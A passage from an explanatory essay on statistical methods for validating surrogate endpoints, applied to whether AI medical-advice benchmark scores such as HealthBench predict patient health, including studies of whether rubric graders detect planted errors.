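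Freedman and colleagues tried it on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men. The drug reduced the log odds of a heart attack or coronary death by 0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol at one year, the reduction was 0.131, so cholesterol explained half the effect. The confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which they called too wide to be useful.

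In their calculations, S truly explains all of the treatment's effect on T. If that effect is twice its standard error, roughly the point at which a trial result becomes significant, the chance of showing that S explains more than half of it is at most 39%. At four standard errors the chance can reach 92%, but the chance of showing that S explains more than three quarters is only about 25%. Few trials have effects that large relative to their standard errors. Buyse and Molenberghs add that if researchers knew the effect on T so precisely, they would no longer need a surrogate for that treatment.

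Errors in measuring S also distort the result. One cholesterol reading is a rough measure of a man's usual level, so adjusting for it removes too little of the treatment effect, and a good surrogate can seem to explain only part of it. An AI grader that misjudges some criteria would cause the same problem.

### A better score and worse health

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named and defined the surrogate paradox, the worst way for a surrogate to fail. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The antiarrhythmic drugs in CAST are the usual example. Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox can occur even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions statisticians had proposed.

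A made-up model contrast shows how. Suppose that health depends on the score and on the model:

T = 2S − 0.5Z

Each unit of the score S adds two units of health T. The new model raises S by 0.2, so someone who knew only the relationship between S and T would predict a gain of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. But the model also lowers T by 0.5 in a way that the criteria don't measure, perhaps because its confident tone persuades some people not to see a doctor. The true effect is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The prediction has the wrong sign even though S predicts T perfectly within each group of patients and raising a patient's score really would improve their health.

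The adjusted effect here is −0.5 and the unadjusted effect is −0.1, so the proportion explained is 1 − (−0.5 ÷ −0.1) = −4, although a true proportion must lie between 0 and 1. The table changes only the example's direct effect, the part that doesn't go through the score.

| Direct effect of the new model | Total effect on health | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0 | +0.4 | 1 |
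| −0.2 | +0.2 | 2 |
| −0.39 | +0.01 | 40 |
| −0.41 | −0.01 | −40 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | −4 |

Changing the direct effect from −0.39 to −0.41 moves the proportion from 40 to −40, because its denominator, the total effect, passes through zero. Total effects near zero are probably common when one competent model replaces another. Proportions above 1 are also misleading. With precise enough data, a proportion of 2 would pass any threshold for the lower confidence limit, even though it means that the new model does direct harm.

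Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, conclude that the proportion explained is not a proportion. They show that it combines the correlation between S and T within treatment groups, the ratio of the treatment's effects on S and T, and how widely S and T vary between patients. The last has nothing to do with the quality of a surrogate. If S and T are perfectly correlated within each group and the treatment changes both by the same amount, but S varies twice as much between patients as T, the proportion explained is 0.5.

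Buyse and Molenberghs had already recommended reporting both the individual-level association between S and T, adjusted for treatment, and the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on T divided by its effect on S. In the eye trial the association was strong (odds ratio 18.5, confidence interval 8.9 to 38.8). The relative effect was 0.94, but its confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. A single trial of ordinary size can therefore show that S and T are associated while providing very little information about how much a given gain in S will improve T.

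### The paradox without a direct effect

The paradox can also occur without harm by another route. In a second made-up example, the new model affects health only through the quality of its answers. Of the patients who ask for advice, 80% have mild complaints and will recover whatever advice they get. The other 20% need urgent care, and for them each unit of score adds one unit of health.

| | Share of patients | Change in score | Health per unit of score | Change in health |
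|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Urgent | 20% | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| All patients | 100% | +0.20 | 0.2 | −0.04 |

The mean score rises by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20. Mean health falls by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because the model worsened the answers that affect health and improved only those that don't. Raising everyone's score by one unit would add 0.2 units of health on average, so a simple prediction would be a gain of 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, the same size as the actual loss.

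A hospital could detect this by analyzing urgent cases separately. An average over all conversations hides it, and a larger trial would only estimate that misleading average more precisely.

### When difficult cases lower both score and health

Both examples assume that we know the effect of S on T. In a real trial, researchers have to estimate it by comparing patients whose conversations scored differently, and those patients also differ in other ways. Randomisation makes the two groups alike, but it doesn't make patients with high scores like patients with low scores. An unmeasured trait may affect both S and T, as in the cancer trials that *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* discusses.

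In medical advice, the difficulty of the case could do this. A patient with several illnesses and vague symptoms is harder to advise and also less likely to recover. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and that the advice makes no difference to anyone:

| | Score, old model | Score, new model | Recover with either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 0.7 | 1.0 | 95% |
| Hard cases | 0.4 | 0.7 | 75% |

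Among users of the old model, the recovery rate is 20 percentage points higher when the score is 0.3 higher. The new model raises every score by 0.3, so a naive forecast would be that the recovery rate rises by 20 points, but it actually stays the same.

Adjusting for the score creates a second error. A conversation that scores 0.7 is an easy case under the old model and a hard one under the new model. Comparing patients with the same score therefore makes the new model appear to lower recovery from 95% to 75%, although it harms nobody. The fitted equation would have the same form as T = 2S − 0.5Z, with a spurious benefit from the score and a spurious direct harm from the model. An analyst with data only on Z, S and T could not distinguish this situation from one in which both effects are real.

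### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis tries to separate them by asking what would have happened to the same patient under different conditions. Write T(z, S(z′)) for a patient's health if they used model z but got answers with the score that model z′ would have earned. The total effect then splits into two parts:

indirect effect = T(1, S(1)) − T(1, S(0))

direct effect = T(1, S(0)) − T(0, S(0))

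Each term is an average over patients. In the example with T = 2S − 0.5Z, the indirect effect is 0.4 and the direct effect is −0.5. The two numbers are much more useful than their sum because a developer could try to keep the gain and remove the harm.

*Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis* (Le Coent, Legrand and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a surrogate by dividing the indirect effect by the total effect. It notes that researchers typically treat a ratio above 0.8 as sufficient, though the field has not agreed on a threshold. The ratio now has a causal meaning, but it is still −4 in the example and unstable when the total effect is small.

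The method needs several assumptions:

- One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. This fails if someone passes the new model's advice to a friend in the other group, or if a doctor who sees both groups learns from it.
- The outcome that researchers observe must be the one that belongs to the treatment and surrogate value the patient actually had, which requires both to be well defined.
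- Nothing outside the analysis may influence both S and T. Researchers would need to measure case difficulty well, preferably before the conversation begins.

Le Coent and colleagues relax the last assumption by adding statistical terms for unexplained differences between patients and between trials, but they can't remove it. Researchers can't confirm from any trial that they have measured everything relevant.

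The effect of a rubric score is particularly hard to define, because different answers can earn the same score. In the earlier ibuprofen example, the second answer scored 0.64 without naming the warning signs. An answer that named them and asked the child's weight, but met no other criterion, would also score 0.64. The two answers could affect the child differently, so a score of 0.64 might not have a single effect. Haemoglobin has a milder form of this problem, because the effect of raising it depends on how the drug does so.

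### Principal stratification

*Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) examines another approach, principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin proposed. It groups patients by two scores: S₀, which their conversation would get with the old model, and S₁, which it would get with the new one. The pair describes the patient before treatment, as age does, so chance still decides who gets which model within each group. Comparing health between the models within a group is therefore fair, even if nobody has measured case difficulty.

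A good surrogate should then meet two conditions. The first, causal necessity, is that the new model has no effect on health in patients whose S₀ and S₁ are equal. The second, causal sufficiency, is that it has an effect in patients whose S₀ and S₁ differ by more than some amount. If T = 2S − 0.5Z, any patients with equal scores would lose 0.5 units of health, so the surrogate would fail causal necessity.

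Each patient uses only one model, so researchers see S₀ or S₁ but never both. Wolfson and Henn set out assumptions that help make up for the missing value. Every patient must have a value of S at the time of measurement, which excludes anyone who goes to hospital before using the model. It also helps if S₀ is the same for everyone, as when S is the blood level of a drug that placebo patients never took. Comparing AI with no AI might come close to that, but comparing two models would not. Researchers could instead assume that the treatment never lowers anyone's S, but that seems unlikely for a model update.

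AI advice offers a partial solution that drugs do not. Researchers could send a patient's opening message to both models and grade both answers, which would give S₀ and S₁ for the first reply. Getting both scores is harder for later replies, because the patient's next message depends on the answer they just read. Models can also answer the same message differently each time, so researchers would need to grade several answers from each.

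Such data would expose the problem in the example with mild and urgent cases, even if nobody had recorded which cases were urgent. Patients whose scores rose by 0.3 would show no change in health, and patients whose scores fell by 0.2 would lose 0.2 units. But average health can fall even when a score passes the formal checks. Suppose the mild patients each gained 0.01 units of health. Every change in score would then come with a change in health, as sufficiency requires, but average health would still fall by 0.032. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that neither this approach nor the estimation of direct and indirect effects fully rules out the paradox.

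### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Chen and colleagues therefore defined a stricter "consistent surrogate", for which the paradox cannot occur. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele (2013) discussed conditions sufficient to avoid the paradox, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* gives them as three questions. Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might the link between surrogate and outcome be due to confounding? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose health depends on the surrogate? In each of the made-up examples above, one answer is yes. An investigator who judges all three answers to be "probably not" can be more confident that the paradox is absent, but hasn't tested for it.

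A version that uses distributions instead of causes appears in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), which credits it to Parast and colleagues (2024). In terms of a model contrast, it has three conditions:

- With either model, patients with higher scores tend to be healthier.
- For every possible cut-off, at least as large a share of conversations scores above it with the new model as with the old.
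- At every score, patients who used the new model are at least as healthy as patients who used the old one.

To see why, first suppose that the old model's users had the new model's distribution of scores, but their average health at each score stayed the same. By the first two conditions, their overall average health could not fall. Then suppose that their average health at each score changed to that of the new model's users. By the last condition, their overall average health could not fall in this step either.

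The condition about cut-offs is stricter than requiring a higher mean. If every answer in the example with mild and urgent cases had started at 0.5, the new model would leave 80% of answers at 0.8 and 20% at 0.3. The mean would rise to 0.7, but the share of answers scoring above 0.4 would fall from 100% to 80%. Developers could easily publish the whole distribution of scores, and anyone could then check this condition for the benchmark's conversations.

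The condition about health at every score is much harder to meet. It fails in the example with T = 2S − 0.5Z and in the example with easy and hard cases. The new model was harmless in the latter, so the condition can reject a harmless model. It also requires data on T from users of both models. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers other conditions that researchers can test using only observed data. But a new model has no observed outcomes until it has been tried on patients.

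Prentice, like DeMets and colleagues after him, treated a surrogate as specific to the treatments being compared. He hoped that evidence might extend to closely related treatments, though he was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general. A trial of two AI models yields one relative effect, for one change of model. Using it to forecast the effect of the next change assumes that the relative effect stays the same, and Molenberghs and colleagues point out that a single trial cannot verify this. After reviewing 88 papers on surrogate evaluation for *Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints*, Ensor, Lee and colleagues (2013) judged the causal methods the most appropriate in theory. They found methods that combine many trials more advanced in practice, mainly because these methods are easier to compute and interpret.

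## Testing a surrogate across many trials

With many trials, researchers can check whether the relative effect stays the same by plotting each trial's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues developed the standard method in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000). According to *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, VanderWeele has argued that this may be the most promising of four general approaches to judging surrogates.

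### Fitting a line through the trials

The method has two stages. The first estimates two treatment effects in each trial i, using data on every patient:

S = μSᵢ + αᵢZ + εS

T = μTᵢ + βᵢZ + εT

Here αᵢ is the effect on the surrogate and βᵢ is the effect on the outcome. The μ terms are averages in the comparison group, and the ε terms are how far a patient is from the average of their own group. The second stage fits a line across trials:

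βᵢ = g₀ + g₁αᵢ + scatter

The first stage gives the individual-level R², the squared correlation between εS and εT, which measures how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients who had the same treatment in the same trial. The second stage gives the trial-level R², the share of the between-trial variation in βᵢ that αᵢ explains. If a new trial measures only the surrogate and the treatment's effect on it is α₀, the predicted effect on the outcome is g₀ + g₁α₀.

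An earlier equation split a treatment's effect on the outcome into b × effect on marker + d, where d is the effect by other routes. If d is unrelated to the effect on the marker, the slope g₁ estimates b, the intercept g₀ estimates the average d, and the scatter around the line shows how much d varies from trial to trial. A model that raised scores but harmed patients by another route would fall far below the line, but we could see this only after a trial had measured its effect on outcomes.

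Each effect comes from comparing randomised groups, so case difficulty does not mislead as it does in a comparison between patients. But effect sizes are not randomly assigned to trials, so trials with larger gains in score may also have younger patients or better clinics, which could explain their larger gains in health.

### Estimation error

The first stage only estimates αᵢ and βᵢ, and errors in the estimates of αᵢ make the line too flat. The errors in αᵢ and βᵢ are also correlated, because both estimates come from the same patients. If chance puts more easy cases in the new model's group, the trial will overestimate the model's effects on both scores and patients' health. Even if the true effects were identical in every trial, the estimated effects would correlate across trials as strongly as S and T correlate between patients. When trials are small, a high trial-level R² may therefore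 mostly reflect the individual-level R².

Giving more weight to larger trials helps only partly. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) uses a model that separates the variation of each trial's estimates around its true effects from the variation in true effects between trials. The model requires the within-trial correlation between the errors in the estimated effects on the surrogate and the outcome. Trial reports usually omit this correlation, so researchers need patient-level data or a published analysis from which to calculate it.

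Attempts to fit models of this kind can also fail. In simulations by Buyse and colleagues, the fitting procedure succeeded in all 500 runs with 50 trials whose true effects varied widely, but in 44% of runs with ten trials whose effects varied little. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) reports similar difficulties with the usual adjustment for estimation error when the endpoints are survival times.

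### One association without the other

Suppose five trials each compare a new model with an old one. Researchers use two rubrics to grade every patient's conversation, then measure the patient's health a month later. The numbers are made up, and the trials are large enough to ignore estimation error.

| | Gain in health | Gain on rubric A | Gain on rubric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
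| Trial 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Trial 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Trial 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Trial 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Correlation between patients' scores and health within each trial | | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Individual-level R² | | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Trial-level R² | | 0 | 0.97 |

Scores on rubric A correlate strongly with patients' health but don't predict which new model will improve health most. This could happen if easy cases produce both high scores and good recoveries, while new models gain points on criteria that don't affect health. Scores on rubric B barely predict an individual patient's health, perhaps because recovery depends mostly on the illness. But an average gain on rubric B across thousands of patients predicts a gain in health very well.

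A hospital choosing between models should prefer rubric B. Assessment bodies reason the same way about drugs. IQWiG, the institute that assesses treatments for Germany's health system, judges a surrogate mainly by the trial-level association because its conclusions are about groups of patients (*General Methods*, 2025). Buyse and colleagues want the individual-level association to be high too, and think a surrogate with a low individual-level R² is unlikely to be good even if its trial-level R² is 1. This warning seems sensible when there are few trials, since five points can fall close to a line by chance. A benchmark score has no individual-level association with health, so the case for using it as a surrogate would have to depend on the trial-level association.

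### Ovarian cancer and failing sight

Buyse and colleagues applied the method to four trials with 1,194 ovarian cancer patients, who received two chemotherapy drugs with or without a third, adriamycin. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the outcome was survival time. Four points were too few to fit the line, so they split the two larger trials by hospital, which gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each.

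They also returned to the trial of interferon for macular degeneration. This time they used the change in vision at six months as the surrogate for the change at one year, and treated each of the trial's 36 centres as a unit.

| | Ovarian cancer | Macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 50 | 36 |
| Individual-level R² | 0.886 | 0.483 |
| Trial-level R² | 0.940 | 0.692 |

They concluded that time to progression could replace survival in trials for advanced ovarian cancer, although doing so would save little time because most patients died within a year of progression. Vision at six months was not a reliable surrogate for vision at one year because both associations were too weak.

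The ovarian result is less impressive than its trial-level R² of 0.940 makes it look, because many of the hospitals were tiny. In one hospital with 12 patients, the estimated effect on the logarithm of time to progression was 1.02, with a standard error of 0.61. Given the individual-level R², estimation error alone would produce a trial-level R² of about 0.89 among hospitals this small. A model that separates estimation error from true variation gave a similar R², 0.951, but with a standard error of 0.098 instead of 0.017.

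The predictions for the two smaller trials are a useful check because they came from a line fitted only to hospitals in the larger trials. For the trial with 274 patients, the predicted effect on the logarithm of survival time was 0.17 and the observed effect was 0.14. For the trial with 125 patients, the predicted effect was 0.10 and the observed effect was 0.03. The agreement is encouraging, but the test is not very demanding because all four estimates have standard errors between 0.13 and 0.22.

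### The surrogate threshold effect

It is hard to know how to use a trial-level R² of 0.8. Sofeu and Rondeau describe two objections from the statistician Mitchell Gail and colleagues. First, perfect prediction requires an R² of 1, which never happens in practice, and it isn't clear how much less is enough. Second, with any lower R², some uncertainty about the outcome remains however many patients the new trial enrols. A trial that measures the outcome directly can keep reducing its uncertainty by enrolling more patients, as far as its budget allows.

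Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. To find this threshold, researchers draw the prediction interval around the regression line and see where its less favourable limit crosses zero.

Suppose that past trials of AI advice have given this line for treatment failure, where a negative log odds ratio means fewer failures with the new model:

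predicted log odds ratio = 0.02 − 0.015 × gain in score

If the standard error of a prediction is 0.10, the upper 95% limit is 0.02 − 0.015 × gain + 1.96 × 0.10. This limit is below zero when the gain is more than 14.4 points (0.216 ÷ 0.015).

| Gain in score | Predicted odds ratio | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.95 | 0.78 to 1.15 |
| 10 points | 0.88 | 0.72 to 1.07 |
| 14.4 points | 0.82 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
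| 20 points | 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.92 |

If treatment fails for 20% of patients with the old model, a ten-point gain predicts a failure rate of 18% with the new one. But the interval runs from about 15% to 21%, so the new model could be slightly worse. A gain of 14.4 points is just enough to put the whole interval below 20%. To be confident that the odds of failure would fall by at least 5%, a hospital would need a gain of about 17.8 points.

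More trials would lower the threshold, but only to a point. Suppose the standard error of 0.10 is √(0.08² + 0.06²), where the 0.08 comes from real differences between trials and the 0.06 from uncertainty about where the line lies. More trials would shrink only the 0.06, so the threshold would still be 11.8 points even if we knew the line exactly.

Holding the standard error constant is a simplification, because uncertainty about the line grows with distance from the average gain in past trials. If past gains had all been between 2 and 10 points, the standard error at 14.4 would be larger than within that range, which would raise the threshold. If the slope were uncertain enough, no gain would be sufficient. The new model's gain is also an estimate, and IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) requires the lower confidence limit of that estimate to exceed the threshold.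 With a margin of error of 3 points, the measured gain would have to be above 17.4.

### Cut-offs and objections to them

The same 2011 report by IQWiG proposed numerical cut-offs, which apply to the correlation R between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome. It first grades the reliability of the validation study, for instance by whether researchers gathered the trials systematically and kept to similar diseases and treatments. If reliability is high, the rules are as follows:

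| Correlation of effects | What an effect on the surrogate can show about the outcome |
|---|---|
| High: R of at least 0.85, including its lower confidence limit | Proof of an effect |
| Medium, or too uncertain to classify | Proof if the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the surrogate lies wholly beyond the threshold effect; an "indication" if only the 80% interval does; otherwise nothing |
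| Low: R of 0.7 or less | Nothing |

Less reliable validation studies support weaker conclusions, and studies of low reliability support none. These cut-offs are for R, not R². An R of 0.85 means that the surrogate explains 72% of the variation (R² = 0.72), whereas some cancer researchers require 85% for a strong surrogate. Vision at six months had a trial-level R of 0.83, so under IQWiG's rules its validity would be unclear, not disproven.

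IQWiG applied its criteria to 15 publications on colon cancer and 6 on breast cancer, and rated their reliability as low overall. Two of the publications found a high correlation between disease-free survival and overall survival in early colon cancer, but IQWiG did not accept this as proof because both were unreliable.

Other bodies mostly avoid numerical thresholds. The FDA's 2018 guidance on qualifying biomarkers doesn't specify numerically how strong the relationship must be, according to a review by NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service. The European Union's guidance for joint assessments of new treatments describes a correlation of 0.85 as high. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, objects that this figure came from IQWiG by way of a 2015 paper and is one member state's value judgment. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* also calls IQWiG's values arbitrary.

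The correlation cut-offs are arbitrary, and IQWiG acknowledges that no threshold is generally accepted. Nothing important changes between a correlation of 0.84 and one of 0.86. The surrogate threshold effect reduces the problem because it replaces a cut-off for R with a confidence level. The confidence level is also a convention, but people can see what it means for their decision.

Another objection is that hardly any surrogate could pass. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated cancer trials in which the true correlation was 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and treatments that cut the hazards of both progression and death by 30%, the chance of reaching "proof" through the threshold effect was about 40%. It exceeded 80% only when the treatments halved both hazards. The chance was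 lower in every scenario when they relied on the correlation alone. Buch and Schönstein work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which has an interest in easier standards, but their results suggest that a validation with five trials may well fail even when the true correlation is high.

IQWiG is cautious because most surrogate endpoints are unreliable and can mislead an assessment. The simulations show that five trials usually contain too little information to tell a good surrogate from a poor one. This doesn't refute IQWiG's concern, and a softer rule would not supply the missing information. One alternative that Buch and Schönstein mention is to use the predicted effect itself instead of the limit of its interval. In the invented example, that would cut the threshold from 14.4 points to 1.3, a gain at which the new model would be as likely to increase treatment failures as to reduce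 them.

### Few trials, similar effects and new kinds of treatment

The number of trials matters more than the number of patients. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* examined progression-free survival, judged from scans, in 11 prostate cancer trials with 9,927 patients in total. The trial-level R² was 0.69, but its confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.87, which includes values IQWiG would call low and others it would call high. A simpler regression on the same trials gave a threshold effect of 0.85, meaning that only a reduction of more than 15% in the hazard of progression or death predicts longer survival.

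It is also hard to fit a line when the effects in past trials are close together. Take the invented line again, with real scatter of 0.08 around it. If the gains in past trials had a standard deviation of 10 points, the trial-level R² would be 0.78. If their standard deviation were 2 points, it would be 0.12, although a ten-point gain would help patients just as much. A low R² can therefore result from treatments that were too similar rather than from a poor surrogate. This could easily happen with AI models, since GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor differed by only 4.2 points on HealthBench Professional.

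Trials that compare AI with no AI would probably widen the range of effects, but they might not lie on the same line as trials that compare two models. *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* allows the relationship between surrogate and outcome to differ from one pair of treatments to another, but this requires more data. When data are scarce, *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for HTA Decision Making*, a report from the health economics society ISPOR, suggests Bayesian methods that share information between classes of treatment. These methods improve precision more when the classes are more alike, and researchers have to judge that similarity partly from information outside the data.

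Surrogates are hardest to justify for a new kind of treatment. All 50 units in the ovarian cancer analysis tested adding the same drug, so a high R² there is little evidence that the surrogate would work for a drug that attacks tumours differently. IQWiG normally accepts a surrogate only after validation with comparable treatments, such as drugs with a similar mode of action. Buyse and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" to assume that a new treatment will follow the line fitted to earlier ones, and say that the justification has to come mainly from biology. Biology is much less help in judging whether a new AI model will follow the line fitted to its predecessors.

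Researchers can test how well the line has predicted so far. Bujkiewicz and colleagues hide one trial's effect on the outcome, predict it from the other trials, check whether the observed effect falls within the prediction interval, and repeat this for every trial. In the prostate cancer analysis, predicted and observed effects agreed for nine of the 11 trials (82%). But when researchers leave out one trial at a time, they usually still fit the line to other trials of similar drugs. Leaving out every trial of one drug class and predicting them all from the rest would better test whether the line predicts well for a new class.

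## Whether rubric scores register dangerous errors in advice

The first step in linking rubric scores to patient outcomes is to test whether the scores track the quality of the advice. Researchers can do this without patients by making an answer worse in a known way and checking whether its score falls. If a dangerous change doesn't lower the score, a new model could be more dangerous than the previous one and still score the same or higher. The harm would then be part of d, the effect on patients that bypasses the surrogate.

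### Planting one error in an answer

Farrow and colleagues ran this test on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from medical cases posted online. They listed 13 types of error that earlier research had found in AI medical answers, and revised the list with help from a panel of clinicians. The list includes wrong doses, invented studies, treatments that are unsafe for the particular patient, and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care.

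OpenAI's model o3 wrote the original answers. Whenever two AI models agreed that a type of error could fit an answer, another model inserted one error of that type into a copy, changing as little else as possible. The model that made the copies did not see the benchmark's criteria. Automated checks rejected copies that changed too much, contained no error that could affect care, or made the error obvious through clumsy wording. In one pair, the original suggests acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection, while the copy suggests aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children.

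Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs. Most disagreements concerned invented evidence, overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and needless urgency. For the other nine error types, reviewers agreed on 84% of pairs, and they always judged that a wrong dose or numerical threshold could change care.

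An AI grader then scored both answers in each pair against the benchmark's own criteria:

| | Original scored higher | Same score | Copy with the error scored higher | Paired AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (1,921 pairs) | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 (0.571 to 0.628) |
| LiveMedBench (2,700 pairs) | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 (0.523 to 0.565) |
| HealthBench Professional (1,723 pairs) | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 (0.501 to 0.531) |

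Paired AUROC is the chance of picking the original answer by choosing the one with the higher score and tossing a coin when the scores are equal. It would be 1 if the original always scored higher and 0.5 if the scores were useless for telling the answers apart. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in 31.1% of pairs and tied in 57.7%, so the paired AUROC is 0.311 + 0.577 ÷ 2, or about 0.60.

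Noisy grading partly explains why some copies scored higher than their originals. When Farrow and colleagues had the same model regrade the HealthBench answers on another day, 13% of pairs changed category.

HealthBench Professional, the benchmark OpenAI now recommends, did worst. One likely reason is that its cases have about two criteria each, compared with about 11 on HealthBench. But adding criteria would not be enough. HealthBench conversations with more criteria had fewer ties but no higher AUROC, because the extra criteria often broke ties in favour of the answer with the error.

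### Which errors cost points

The results varied greatly by type of error. For HealthBench, Farrow and colleagues also had three AI models judge whether any question-specific criterion concerned the content the error changed.

| Planted error | Original scored higher | Paired AUROC | Cases with no criterion covering the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 72.8% | 0.846 | 24% |
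| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 0.516 | 95% |

A physician who writes criteria for a question about chest pain will expect a good answer to mention emergency care, but nobody can list every number that an answer might get wrong. Suppose the mother in the earlier example had stated her feverish child's weight, and an answer had recommended ten times the right dose of ibuprofen. The answer would lose no points for this mistake because none of the six criteria concerns whether the dose is correct.

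HealthBench scores usually fall when an answer wrongly tells a patient to wait, an error that could easily be fatal. On HealthBench Professional, however, the AUROC for the same error was 0.531, which is not clearly better than chance. Even individual HealthBench criteria that covered the error had an AUROC of only 0.61, so the grader often gave the same verdict on answers with and without it.

A rough calculation suggests that a benchmark score might fall very little if dosage errors became more frequent. In pairs with a planted dosage error, the original scored higher 19.9% of the time and lower 11.6% of the time, a net difference of 8.3 percentage points. Suppose a new model gets the dose wrong in one answer in ten, the old model never does, and each change in score is worth 10 points. The benchmark score would fall by 0.1 × 0.083 × 10 = 0.08 points. The standard error of a score on all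 5,000 conversations is about six times as large, and a slight gain in completeness would more than offset the drop.

Better graders help somewhat. On a second set of HealthBench pairs, the AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1 as grader, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was much better at detecting unsafe treatments, but its AUROC for wrong thresholds was only 0.54.

Rubric scores may be less sensitive to errors in answers from better models. The AUROC for detecting planted errors was highest (0.664) for answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, which scored 19 on HealthBench, and lowest (0.608) for answers by o3, which scored 61. Answer length explains about 35 to 43% of the differences between models, since o3 writes more and errors in long answers lower the score less often. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if it is real, scores become less sensitive to errors just as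 models become good enough for hospitals to use.

### Two remedies and their false alarms

To penalize errors that the rubric did not cover, Farrow and colleagues added one criterion for each of the 13 types. The grader then caught 91% of invented evidence, 86% of needless urgency and 62% of wrong treatments, but only 31% of wrong doses, 17% of wrong thresholds and 2% of omissions. These figures are optimistic because the criteria described exactly the kinds of error that the researchers had planted.

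Some of the criteria also penalised good answers. The grader marked about 45% of the original answers as failing to ask for necessary information. To test whether it could recognise invented evidence, the researchers replaced the fake studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024. The grader labelled 29 of them fabricated, in one case because a study from 2026 was "in the future". It also rejected eight of ten real studies published before 2024. The grader therefore seems to have reached its 91% detection rate by flagging nearly any added study, rather than by telling real studies from fake ones.

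The other remedy was to check claims by web search, which Farrow and colleagues tested on 380 HealthBench pairs whose scores had tied. GPT-4.1 divided each answer into about 32 claims, ran a Google search on each, and judged whether the results supported it. The method extracted the planted error as a claim in 89% of pairs and found it unsupported in 88% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that had not lowered the score.

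But in 55% of pairs it also found the original text unsupported. Nobody had checked the original answers for mistakes, so some of these findings may be real errors by o3. Until someone separates the real errors from the false alarms, a difference between two models in the number of unsupported claims would be hard to interpret.

### Errors that models make by themselves

Planting errors in advice tests whether a score registers them, but it doesn't measure how often models make each kind of error. If the models with the best scores also made the fewest dosage errors, the score could predict safety even though the criteria rarely cover doses. To test this, researchers have to count the errors that models make on their own and compare the counts with rubric scores.

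*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 282 questions that patients and carers had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Oncology fellows, doctors in specialist training, wrote 3,130 criteria for the answers. Separately, two AI models with web search checked the facts, and a claim counted as an error only if both called it wrong. The researchers checked 100 answers by hand and found a false positive rate of 5.8% and a false negative rate of 3.2%.

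o3 had the highest rubric score, at 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other GPT models. Zhao and colleagues point to a similar contrast in OpenAI's own figures for HealthBench Hard, where o3 scored higher than a version of GPT-5 (31.6 versus 25.5) but hallucinated more than three times as often (12.9% versus 3.6%).

Rubric scores are of some use as a guide to accuracy. Open-source models had much higher error rates than proprietary ones, up to 54% of answers, and the best open-source model scored only 66.3% on the rubrics. The scores may well separate poor models from good ones but help little in identifying the most accurate of several leading models, which is the choice hospitals mostly face.

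### Flawed criteria and AI-written criteria

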